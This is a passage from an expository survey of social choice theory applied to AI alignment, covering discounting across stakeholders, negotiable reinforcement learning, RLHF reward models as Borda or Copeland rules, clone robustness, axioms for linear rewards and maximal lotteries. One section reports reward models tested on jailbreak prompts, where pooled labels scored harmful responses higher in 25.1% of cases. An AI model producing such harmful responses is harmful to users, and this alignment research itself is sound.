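$$w_1\gamma_1D_1 + w_2\gamma_2D_2 = \gamma_G\,(w_1D_1 + w_2D_2)$$

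Because any preferences are allowed, we can choose a case in which member 1 is indifferent between the continuations and member 2 is not. Then $D_1 = 0$, and the equation gives $\gamma_2 = \gamma_G$. Swapping the members' roles gives $\gamma_1 = \gamma_G$. The group's discount factor must therefore equal every member's, which is impossible if the members' factors differ.

### One remembered number per objective

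Pitis's repair is to let the weights depend on what has happened so far. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor and divides by the group's:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_G}$$

If both weights start at 1 and we set $\gamma_G$ to 1 for simplicity, the weights after one day are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Play is then worth 0.25 and work 0.27, the same values the person gave them the day before, so the person works. After ten days, the weight on work is about 357 times the weight on play.

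The agent has to remember only one extra number per objective, much as a fair agent remembers each person's past gains. If it kept its full history instead, the number of states could grow exponentially with time. The theorem does not determine $\gamma_G$, and Pitis treats the choice as a moral question for later work.

When the discount factors are constant, the best policy needs no memory beyond a step counter. Bahmani and colleagues use one in an algorithm that first finds the best long-run policy for the most patient person, using the others' preferences to break ties in order of patience. It then works backwards to find the early steps at which departing from that policy raises the sum. The algorithm is efficient unless two discount factors are extremely close. Finding the best memoryless policy, however, is NP-hard, so requiring this simpler kind of policy can make the problem harder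 and the result worse.

### Ada, Bertha and later generations

Economists had already debated this problem. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that if people discount differently, any Pareto-efficient way of aggregating their utilities is either dictatorial or time-inconsistent. In their laboratory experiments, three quarters of the participants acting as social planners were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2 per cent were time-consistent.

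Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that the proof also assumes time invariance, meaning that the group ranks future outcomes the same way whenever it is asked. Without that assumption, the group can be consistent if it shrinks each person's weight in line with that person's discount factor. Pitis proposed the same repair seven years later. Millner and Heal also object that the laboratory planners made only one-off choices, which cannot show whether anyone would have abandoned a plan.

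Millner and Heal use an example to defend letting impatient people lose influence over time. Ada and Bertha are 60-year-old twins who inherit a fortune, which a planner splits equally between them. Ten years later, impatient Ada has spent most of her share and Bertha has saved most of hers. A time-invariant planner would ignore the past and divide the remaining money equally again, which would punish Bertha for saving. A planner with shrinking weights would let each twin keep what she has left. Shrinking the weights is equivalent to keeping them fixed and counting each twin's utility from the day of the inheritance, so Ada's early spending still counts.

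The argument is weaker when different people are alive at different times. Dynamic consistency then makes the first generation a dictator, because every later generation has to carry out its plan. Giving every generation a positive weight hardly helps. Pitis notes that with infinitely many generations and bounded utilities, some finite number of early ones would still decide everything. Ignoring time and choosing the best constant policy instead gives the first generation too little weight. In the Peril, it selects constant work, even though playing on the first day would benefit the first generation without harming later ones.

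Pitis suggests two compromises. One lets each decision-maker commit the agent for only $N$ steps, after which the weights return to their starting values. Because of discounting, this costs the first decision-maker little: playing once and then working for 30 days is already worth more than always working, whatever happens afterwards. The other, historical discounting, gradually replaces old weights with current ones:

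$$w_i \leftarrow \eta\,w_i\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_G} + (1-\eta)\,w_i^{\text{now}}$$

Here $w_i^{\text{now}}$ is the weight that the present generation would choose, and $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. Pitis tests this in a version of the Peril in which people gradually come to value occasional play instead of daily play:

| $\eta$ | What the agent does | Value to the first decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
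| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every tenth day | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 days, then every tenth day | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every tenth day | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every tenth day | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

With $\eta = 0.98$, the first decision-maker loses almost nothing, but later generations wait 50 days to get what they want. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) similarly suggests that a society might not want decisions about a resource to depend on who received it ten years ago. Bertha might disagree, so the right amount of forgetting depends on whether the people who made the earlier choices now face the consequences.

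### Betting on a cake

Harsanyi's theorem also requires everyone to agree on the probabilities, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that arguments for aligning AI with aggregated preferences often rely on the theorem. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studied what happens when people disagree about the probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) and *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) developed the result. These papers use "principals" for the people an agent serves.

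In the main example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$. Before they see the cake, both prefer the second policy.

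No fixed weights on their utilities produce this policy. The robot gives the whole cake to Bob if Alice's share of the weight is below one third, gives it to Alice if her share is above two thirds, and splits it in between. At either boundary, two of these options tie, but there is still one person who never gets the whole cake.

To be Pareto optimal by the principals' own beliefs, the agent must multiply each principal's starting weight by the probability that this principal gave to what the agent has observed:

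$$w_i \times P_i(\text{observations} \mid \text{actions})$$

The robot must also use each principal's own beliefs to estimate how well an action will serve that principal. If the starting weights are equal and the cake is red, the weights become 0.45 for Alice and 0.05 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 13.5, and splitting it scores 10. If each had been only 60 per cent sure of the colour, the weights would be 0.3 and 0.2. Giving Alice the whole cake would then score 9 and splitting it 10, so the robot would split it.

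The proof uses an imaginary coin toss to pick either Alice or Bob. The world then works as that person believes, and only that person's utility counts. Each person's chance of being picked is their starting weight. Maximising expected utility in this problem is the same as maximising the weighted sum of the utilities Alice and Bob each expect, and every Pareto-optimal policy does this for some weights. As the agent gathers evidence about who was picked, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

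This has the same form as Pitis's repair. In both cases, the group maximises a fixed weighted sum as judged at the start, and the weights change only when we look at the decision from a later date. If people differ in both patience and beliefs, we multiply each person's weight by one factor for patience and another for beliefs.

Desai and colleagues tested such an agent on a simulated frozen lake. One principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that one move in five would slip. On a lake where moves always succeeded, the agent set out for goal 2, but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. On a slippery lake, its first move slipped. The first principal had considered this impossible, so its weight fell immediately and permanently to zero. An overconfident principal can therefore lose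 all influence under this rule, and a principal who is losing influence may want to end the agreement.

### Is the bet a good deal?

Pitis objects that these bargains are socially suboptimal when the agent knows more than its principals. In the cake example, Alice and Bob expect a combined utility of 54, but whatever the cake's colour, one gets 30 and the other gets nothing. Splitting the cake would have given them 40 in total.

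The objection does not depend on adding up their utilities. Suppose the robot knows that Alice is right about the 90 per cent. It then estimates that the bet is worth 27 to Alice and 3 to Bob. It could instead ignore the cake's colour, giving Alice the whole cake with a probability of 0.7 and splitting it otherwise. That would still be worth 27 to Alice, but 6 to Bob.

Economists call this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes it as a consensus that people reach only because they disagree about both tastes and beliefs. Always respecting unanimous preferences can also make the group a dictatorship. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts earlier theorems showing that this happens whenever members' beliefs differ and the group must have one set of beliefs and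 one utility function of its own.

Critch, Desai and Russell keep the Pareto principle and drop the requirement that the group have its own beliefs, separate from its values. Pitis would keep fixed weights and have the agent judge everyone's interests by the agent's own probabilities. The Pareto principle would then apply only to the preferences people would have if they held those probabilities, not to their actual preferences.

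Pitis's position is more convincing when the agent knows more than the principals and can show it. But then it could tell them first, and if they believed it, they would have no disagreement left to bet on. Critch assumes that the principals have already considered each other's views and still disagree, and lists the trading of information as an unsolved problem. If the principals do not trust the agent, they may never agree to share one that would overrule them. Critch and Russell worry that nations in this position would race to build separate systems. Even so, being right about ice is a strange reason for someone's goals to count for more, and the only justification is that both principals agreed to the terms beforehand.

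### One discount factor and one simulator

By default, ordinary scalarised training replaces each stakeholder's discount factor with one chosen by the developer, and their beliefs with a single training environment. Either choice may be defensible. Pitis raises the possibility of an objectively correct discount factor, which would remove the impossibility but override people's own time preferences.

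The discount factor makes no difference to a language model trained on single answers, but it matters for agents that act over months or years. Developers of such agents can keep a separate reward and discount factor for each stakeholder and let the agent track how the weights change. They also have to let the agent's policy change over time. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) finds that this can help even with a single objective. With non-exponential discounting, a method that let the policy change over time reached high returns faster than one that did not.

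Keeping beliefs separate is harder because the agent needs a model of the environment for each stakeholder, and trial and error in one environment teaches it only how that environment works.

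## How a reward model trained on pooled comparisons acts as a voting rule

Training a language model on single answers avoids the problem of conflicting discount factors, but its developers still have to combine the judgments of people who disagree. In standard RLHF, fitting the reward model combines these judgments implicitly, and under ideal conditions it works as a Borda count.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

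Take one prompt and a fixed list of answers. Suppose annotators have compared every pair equally often, and there are enough labels to know $P(y \succ z)$, the share of annotators who prefer answer $y$ to answer $z$. Suppose also that the model is free to assign any score to each answer. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that $y$ beats $z$ with probability $\sigma(r(y)-r(z))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training minimises the loss

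$$-\sum_{y \neq z} P(y \succ z)\,\ln \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

The proof takes four steps:

1. If we raise $r(y)$ slightly, the comparison with $z$ changes the loss at the rate $\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - P(y \succ z)$, which is the predicted win rate minus the actual one.
2. At the best fit these rates must add up to zero, because otherwise moving $r(y)$ would lower the loss. Therefore

$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z)$$

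3. The right-hand side is the average number of answers that an annotator ranks below $y$, which is $y$'s Borda count per annotator.
4. Add ½ to both sides for a comparison of $y$ with itself. The sum on the left now covers the same list of answers whichever $y$ we pick, and every other term in it is larger when $r(y)$ is larger. An answer with a higher score therefore has a higher Borda count, and answers with equal scores have equal counts.

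In the running example, two annotators rank A, B, C and one ranks C, B, A. The fitted scores are about 0.47 for A, 0 for B and −0.47 for C. The model predicts that A beats B 61 per cent of the time and beats C 72 per cent of the time. The true figure is 67 per cent in both cases, so each prediction is wrong, but the two predictions have the same sum as the two true figures.

An answer that wins every comparison has no best finite score, since raising its score always lowers the loss. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, add a small penalty on large scores, which makes the best score finite without changing the ranking. The theorem still holds if some answers appear in more comparisons than others, as long as both answers in a pair come from the same distribution. An answer's Borda count is then its chance of beating a random draw from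 that distribution.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 2 to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Lester Ford did so independently in 1957. All four assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was true. Anderson and colleagues stated the link to Borda in nearly its present form in 2009. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied this link to RLHF, using the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity.

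### What Borda rewards

The Borda count uses only rankings, so it doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students. Suppose leaving the grant out is worth 1 point to 80 per cent of users, and including it is worth 20 points to the rest. Including it raises average utility by 3.2 points, but users prefer leaving it out by 80 to 20.

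If annotators differ only by random noise that follows the same distribution for every answer, the learned ranking usually matches the ranking by average utility. The two rankings diverge when some answers are more divisive than others. In a simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, each answer was a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an answer's utility equalled the number. From 0.8 up, its utility was either twice the number or zero, with equal probability. Average utility rose steadily across the range, but the Borda count dropped from about 0.9 to 0.45 at 0.8, where answers became divisive. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

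Borda can also pass over a majority's favourite. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins because nobody ranks it last, even though a majority puts blue first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that favouring broadly acceptable options in this way may help explain why chatbots so often give a "safe average" answer, even without explicit safety training. That is plausible, but instructions to annotators and other stages of training could produce the same blandness.

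The hidden context can also be the value used to judge the responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset from Anthropic in which half the comparisons record which response is more helpful and half record which is less harmful. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful response.

| Training labels | Scored the harmful response higher | Agreed with annotators about helpfulness |
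|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Pooling the labels traded one value off against the other at a rate nobody had chosen. The result fits the Borda theorem, though other ways of averaging might have produced a similar result. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained a model that predicts a range of possible scores for each response. Judging responses by the bottom of that range cut the 25.1 per cent to 13.4 per cent and lowered agreement about helpfulness only to 66.2 per cent.

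### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Many developers treat disagreement as noise and keep only the majority's preference on each pair. Every $P(y \succ z)$ is then 0 or 1, so the sum in step 2 counts how many other answers an answer beats by majority vote. Copeland's rule ranks answers by this number. It selects blue in the colour example, since blue beats both red and green by three votes to two.

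A difference in training labels explains an apparent conflict in the literature. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) likens training on a reward model to finding a Copeland winner. That is right if each comparison is labeled with the majority's preference, but if the reward model is trained on all the individual labels, the rule is Borda's.

Unlike Borda, Copeland's rule always selects a Condorcet winner if there is one. But it counts a 51 to 49 majority the same as a unanimous vote. Taking majorities first is even worse for the students who need the Pell Grant, because it deletes the 20 per cent of labels that recorded their view.

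### Near-duplicate answers

The Borda count depends on which alternatives are on the list, and for a language model that list depends partly on which responses happen to be sampled. Suppose ten annotators compare a joke, a plain answer and a refusal. Seven rank them in that order. The other three find the joke offensive and rank the plain answer first, the refusal second and the joke last. If a response gets one point each time an annotator ranks it above another response, the joke wins with 14 points to the plain answer's 13. The developers then add a second refusal with slightly different wording, and the annotators split evenly on which refusal is better. The plain answer now wins with 23 points to the joke's 21, although no annotator has changed their ranking of the original three responses.

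| Answer | Borda points, one refusal | Fitted score | Borda points, two refusals | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 14 | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| Plain answer | 13 | −0.16 | 23 | 0.27 |
| Refusal (each) | 3 | −1.82 | 8 | −1.61 |

The plain answer now wins, although no annotator's preferences have changed. All ten annotators prefer it to a refusal, but only seven prefer the joke to a refusal, so each extra refusal helps the plain answer more than the joke.

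The third step of RLHF can magnify such small differences. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight on the KL penalty. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the joke and the plain answer start out equally likely, the trained model gives the joke about five times as often as the plain answer in the first case, and the plain answer about 14 times as often as the joke in the second.

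Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if adding an answer that is similar enough to an existing one gives the two almost the same reward and hardly changes any other reward. The standard fit fails this test. Their repair weights each comparison by how distinctive the two answers are:

$$-\sum_{y \neq z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\ln \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

(The full version also penalises large scores.) The weight $w(y)$ is the chance that a random point from the space of all possible answers is nearer to $y$ than to any other answer on the list. Two near-identical refusals split the weight that one would have had, so in the example the joke returns to first place. In a synthetic test with neural networks, adding clones changed which topic had the highest reward under the standard fit, but barely changed the weighted fit's rewards.

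The method requires the developer to choose a space of possible answers and a measure of distance. The guarantee also assumes that nearby answers win at similar rates. A measure based on shared words would not satisfy this assumption, because it could treat two instructions as near-duplicates when they differ only by the word "not". The weights also affect answers that have no duplicates. A bizarre answer far from all the others represents a large region of the space, so comparisons with it count heavily.

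Majority labels do not solve the problem either. In a majority cycle between x, y and z, each answer wins one pairwise vote. If y beats z, adding a second copy of z gives y another win and breaks the tie in y's favour.

### When a reward model overrules everyone

When each answer's score can be set independently, the fitted reward model always respects unanimity. If everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer has a higher Borda count and so gets a higher score. But a reward model also has to score answers it has never seen, so it calculates scores from features of the text. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, which they call linear social choice. Each answer has a known list of features, and both the annotators' utilities and the learned reward are weighted sums of those features.

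They prove that unanimity can then fail. The result covers the Bradley–Terry loss and any other convex function of the losing answer's score minus the winning answer's, provided that the function either never decreases or is strictly convex, and that it can fall below its value at a tie. For each such loss, there is a set of answers and annotators for which the linear reward that minimizes the loss ranks an answer below one that everyone likes less. The same examples violate pairwise majority consistency, which requires the reward to reproduce the majority's ranking whenever such a ranking exists and a linear reward can express it.

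Their proof uses six answers. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) reports that one of the proof's numbers is wrong but can be corrected. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a proof that needs only four answers. The next table adapts that four-answer construction with invented numbers. Two thirds of the annotators care only about helpfulness and one third only about safety.

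| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Fitted score, relative to L |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.1 | 3.1 | −0.007 |
| L | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| M | 1 | 1 | 0.43 |
| N | 4 | 0 | 0.88 |

K is more helpful and safer than L, so everyone prefers it, but it gets a lower score. The fitted weights are 0.10 on helpfulness and −0.16 on safety, so being safer lowers the score.

The negative weight comes from the disputed comparisons. Two thirds of annotators prefer M to L, and the same two thirds prefer N to M, so the best fit gives the two steps similar gains in score. With weights $h$ on helpfulness and $s$ on safety, the gains are $h - 2s$ and $3h - s$, which are equal only if $s = -2h$. The comparison between K and L works against a negative weight, but these answers are so similar that changing the weights hardly improves the fit for that pair. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to spending a limited budget.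 Disagreement limits how large the scores can grow, and comparisons that are common, or between very different answers, have the most influence on how the budget is spent.

A linear reward that scored only helpfulness would have agreed with the majority on every pair, including K over L. Minimizing the loss gives different weights because the loss measures how closely the reward's predictions match the win rates, not whether it orders every pair correctly.

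### Repairs for linear rewards

Fitting the reward to majority labels restores majority consistency but not unanimity. Ge and colleagues prove that no linear rule can guarantee unanimity if it uses only the winner of each majority vote. Such a rule treats a bare majority the same as a unanimous one. When no linear reward can reproduce all the majority results, the rule has to reverse some of them, and one of those may have been unanimous.

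Their alternative, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, uses both kinds of information:

1. Count how many majority votes each answer wins.
2. Rule out every ranking that reverses a unanimous preference or that no linear reward could produce.
3. Put first the answer with the most wins that can come first in a remaining ranking. Fill second place in the same way, given the first, and continue down the list.

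Each check is a small linear program, so the method is efficient. In the example it ranks the answers N, M, K, L. It satisfies unanimity and majority consistency, ranks first any answer that most annotators put first, and keeps the winner in first place if an annotator moves it up their own ranking. Ge and colleagues present it as a theoretical benchmark rather than a competitor to RLHF. The method needs the majority verdict on every pair of answers, and it assumes that each annotator's own ranking is linear in the chosen features.

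Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual kind of loss and change the data. They prove that linear rewards respect unanimity if the differences between compared answers point in every direction equally often and all have the same length, provided at least two annotators have different priorities. The guarantee also covers answers outside the training data. Covering directions equally is not enough if the lengths differ. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but covering all directions equally may require reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones.

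Majority consistency still fails under these conditions, though Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it is desirable. With two groups of annotators, it requires the reward to jump from one group's priorities to the other's when a group's share passes 50 per cent. They also suggest treating principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters. Unanimity matters more in that case, because a few principles will agree far more often than many people will.

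Nasipuri and colleagues ask when a linear reward can satisfy the axioms. It always can if the number of answers is at most one more than the number of features, barring coincidences such as three answers on one line. With more answers, some rankings cannot be produced by any linear reward. Their method therefore adds a correction to each answer's linear score, and looks for the smallest corrections that satisfy every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible, since majority preferences that form a cycle cannot all be satisfied. The corrections don't help score new answers, so a second version also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong.

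They tested this on data from an experiment in which groups of five people ranked four statements written by a language model. Each trial used 500 groups and 768 features from an existing text encoder.

| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Linear part of the second version | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The 22.71 per cent is partly due to the Borda count, since even an unrestricted fit can disagree with a majority. But an unrestricted fit would not have reversed any unanimous preferences, so the 2.24 per cent shows that the failure also occurs outside constructed examples. Nasipuri and colleagues counted reversals among the comparisons they had used for fitting, so the table does not show which method would work better on new statements.

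### Larger models and trained features

Both axioms can still fail with a more flexible reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for rewards that are polynomials of any fixed degree. Unanimity can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width, if the size of their parameters is suitably limited. They conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and of transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

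These proofs fix the type of reward model first and then construct data on which it fails. A more flexible model requires more elaborate data. A linear reward fails with four answers, while the construction for a polynomial of degree 10 uses 112, placed very precisely. A developer instead starts with the data and can make the model larger. A large enough model could give every answer in the training data its own score, which would restore the Borda ranking and therefore unanimity on those answers. It would not guarantee unanimity on the new answers that the policy produces during reinforcement learning.

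The linear theory holds a reward model's features fixed, but large reward models usually learn them from the comparisons too. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's excess loss into embedding loss, which comes from features that fail to distinguish answers people judge differently, and agreement cost, which comes from preferences that no single score can represent.

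Suppose the annotators' preferences form a majority cycle, with two thirds preferring x to y, two thirds y to z, and two thirds z to x. If x and z have the same features, the model must give them the same reward, although most annotators prefer z to x. If the features distinguish all three, a perfect fit requires x's reward to exceed y's by $\ln 2$, y's to exceed z's by $\ln 2$, and z's to exceed x's by $\ln 2$. No rewards can satisfy this, because the three differences must sum to zero.

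Dong and colleagues prove that richer features reduce the embedding loss but raise a lower bound on the agreement cost. They found the same pattern in simulations and in data on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, using features from existing text encoders. Total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features, presumably because of how the rewards were constrained or fitted. Richer features cannot make the best possible fit worse, because a flexible reward model could ignore the extra detail.

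Dong and colleagues also analyse training in which the features, the reward and the policy's answers all change from round to round. Neither part of the loss is guaranteed to fall, and the process can settle only when every answer the policy still gives has the same reward. However, in their setup, each round pushes the policy further towards high-scoring answers without any constraint. In standard RLHF, the KL penalty ties the policy to its starting model, so training can settle while the rewards still differ.

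## What pairwise comparisons leave out, and policies chosen by lottery

A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not by how much, so even a reward model that reproduced every win rate exactly could favour the wrong answer. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1, 60 per cent of people prefer answer y to answer z by 0.1, and the other 40 per cent prefer z by 0.9. Answer y would win a vote, but z is better on average by $0.4 \times 0.9 - 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.30$.

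People do not always choose the answer they like better, and here their mistakes help. Suppose each person follows a Bradley–Terry model of their own and chooses y over z with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(y)-u(z))\big)$$

In this section $\beta$ measures how reliably choices follow utilities, and has nothing to do with the weight on the KL penalty. The results for three values of $\beta$ are:

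| $\beta$ | People who prefer y by 0.1 choose y | People who prefer z by 0.9 choose y | Overall share for y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 39% | 46% |
| 5 | 62% | 1% | 38% |
| 50 | 99% | 0% | 60% |

At $\beta = 5$, people with a weak preference choose almost at random, while people with a strong one almost always choose the answer they prefer, so z wins. At $\beta = 50$, nearly everyone chooses the answer they prefer, so a utility gap of 0.1 produces nearly the same choices as a gap of 0.9. The winner changes at a $\beta$ of about 16. Less noisy answers can therefore carry less information about the intensity of preferences. When $\beta$ is small, the winning margin is close to proportional to the difference in average utility, but a developer needs very many comparisons to detect it.

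This works only if everyone is equally noisy. Doubling a person's utilities has the same effect on their choices as doubling their $\beta$, so their choices can't show whether they answer carelessly or care little. Assuming a shared $\beta$ therefore amounts to assuming a common unit of utility.

### How much average utility a rule can lose

Halpern and colleagues note that average utility cannot be recovered from win rates unless the chance of choosing an answer rises in a straight line with the gap in utility. The logistic curve is not straight. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by a rule's distortion:

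$$\text{distortion} = \text{worst case of}\;\; \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility of the rule's choice}}$$

The worst case is taken over all populations whose utilities lie between 0 and 1. The number of comparisons is unlimited, so the distortion is not caused by small samples. A distortion of 2 means that the rule might achieve only half the possible utility.

Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose one answer on a long list is special. A minority of 19.9 per cent gives it a utility of 1 and every other answer 0, while everyone else gives it 0 and every other answer 0.1. With $\beta = 5$, every comparison then splits evenly. The special answer is worth 0.199 on average and each of the others 0.080, but if each person makes only one comparison, nothing in the data shows which answer is special. Any rule will probably pick one of the others and get about 40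 per cent of the available utility. If we lengthen the list and shrink both the 0.1 and the minority, the ratio approaches

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is 2.53 for $\beta = 5$ and close to $\beta/2$ for larger values. The cause is the curve's shape. It is steepest where two answers are nearly equal, so a slight preference moves the win rate by up to 1.25 per unit of utility, whereas a preference of the full size 1 moves it by only 0.49. Per unit of utility, people who hardly care can have 2.53 times as much influence as people who care a great deal.

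When each person makes several comparisons, a rule could in principle use patterns within one person's answers. The bound still applies to any rule that rarely picks an option that loses every majority comparison, and most familiar voting rules meet this condition.

How bad this is depends on $\beta$. If someone choosing between the best and worst possible answers picks the worst 1 per cent of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34, which Gölz and colleagues consider reasonable for a worst case. Noiseless votes give worse guarantees, because the distortion of any rule that picks a single winner then grows at least as fast as the square of the number of options, and Borda's is infinite.

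### Why RLHF can do worse

Without a KL penalty, RLHF puts all its probability on the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that Borda's distortion is at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large, and at most of order $\beta^2$. For $\beta = 5$, their formulas give a distortion between 3.5 and 6.4.

Borda does worse than the unavoidable minimum because it scores answers against a pool rather than against each other. If one common answer appears in most comparisons, two contenders may rarely be compared with each other, and the curve can distort each one's results against the common answer. In the population that Gölz and colleagues construct, the best answer ties with the common answer, but a much worse one narrowly beats the common answer, so Borda picks the worse one.

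The distortion can grow exponentially in $\beta$ when there is a limit on how far the policy may move from a reference model. The paper's example has three kinds of answer, which we call the favourite, the fallback and the niche answer. A large majority values them at 1, $1/\beta$ and 0 respectively. A tiny minority values only the niche answer, at 1. With $\beta = 10$ and a minority of one person in 2,200, the fallback is worth about 220 times as much as the niche answer on average, and it wins 73 per cent of their direct comparisons.

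But suppose almost all the comparisons involve the favourite. The majority nearly always chooses it, so its few losses come largely from the minority. The niche answer beats the favourite in about 5 of every 10,000 comparisons between them, and the fallback beats it in about 3.5, so the reward model scores the niche answer higher than the fallback. That does no harm while the policy can give the favourite. If the reference model almost never produces the favourite, though, the limit forces a choice between the other two, and RLHF wrongly picks the niche answer.

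The example requires an extraordinary mismatch, in which the favourite appears in the comparisons about 3,100 times as often as either alternative but is so rare in the reference model that training can barely raise its probability. A policy that gave the favourite only 1 per cent of the time would earn 22 times as much as the niche answer does.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues confirm in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the mismatch is what matters. They analyse RLHF with clipped rewards, where $B$ is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference model. In a representative range of penalty strengths, the distortion is of order $\beta B$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the comparisons come from the reference model itself, the distortion is of order $\beta$, which is the best possible up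 to a constant. This favours developers who collect comparisons on their own model's answers over those who reuse comparisons of other models' answers.

When the two answers in a comparison are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit for a given $\beta$, even with no restriction on how far the policy can move. For example, with $\beta = 5$, three equally large groups might all value one answer at 0.333, while a second answer is worth 0 to one group and 0.488 to the other two. The second answer has a lower average value, 0.325, but it wins 50.9 per cent of comparisons with the first, because two moderate gains move the win rate slightly more than one large loss. We can extend this into a chain in which each new answer narrowly beats the one before but has a lower average value. If people mostly compare neighbouring answers, the scores rise along the whole chain while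 average utility falls towards zero.

Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users choose between answers from two anonymous models, also fits a Bradley–Terry model and shows new and highly ranked models more often. This makes such an error possible there, though they do not establish that one has occurred.

### Maximal lotteries

A reward model has to put answers in order, even when the majority's preferences go round in a circle. Suppose 40 per cent of people rank three answers x, y, z, 35 per cent rank them y, z, x, and 25 per cent rank them z, x, y. The majority margins, meaning the share who prefer one answer minus the share who prefer the other, are:

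| Comparison | Result | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| x against y | 65 to 35 | 0.30 |
| y against z | 75 to 25 | 0.50 |
| z against x | 60 to 40 | 0.20 |

Whichever answer we pick, a majority prefers a different one. Borda picks y, although 65 per cent would rather have x.

A maximal lottery picks at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other answer or lottery beats it on average. Let the probabilities of x, y and z be $p$, $q$ and $r$. Against a rival that always gives x, our lottery loses by 0.30 when it draws y and wins by 0.20 when it draws z, so breaking even requires $0.20r = 0.30q$. Against y it wins by 0.30 with x and loses by 0.50 with z, so $0.30p = 0.50r$. The probabilities must add up to 1, which gives

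$$p = 0.5, \qquad q = 0.2, \qquad r = 0.3$$

The lottery also breaks even against z, since $0.50 \times 0.2 = 0.20 \times 0.5$. Any rival lottery mixes the three answers, so it cannot do better against this lottery than the best of them does.

The same idea works for any number of options. Suppose two players each name an option, and the player whose option is preferred by a majority wins the majority margin from the other. Because the game treats both players alike, neither can have an advantage, so by John von Neumann's minimax theorem each has a random strategy that never loses on average, whatever the other does. Germain Kreweras proposed using this strategy as a voting rule in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed the theory. When there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it.

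Exact duplicates do no harm, because two copies of z would split its 0.3 probability. But Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates can still change the lottery, however similar they are.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nobody can list every answer that a language model might give. Nash learning from human feedback, a method published by Rémi Munos and colleagues in 2024, plays the same game with whole policies. Let $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ be the chance that people prefer an answer drawn from policy $\pi$ to one drawn from $\pi'$. The method looks for

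$$\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

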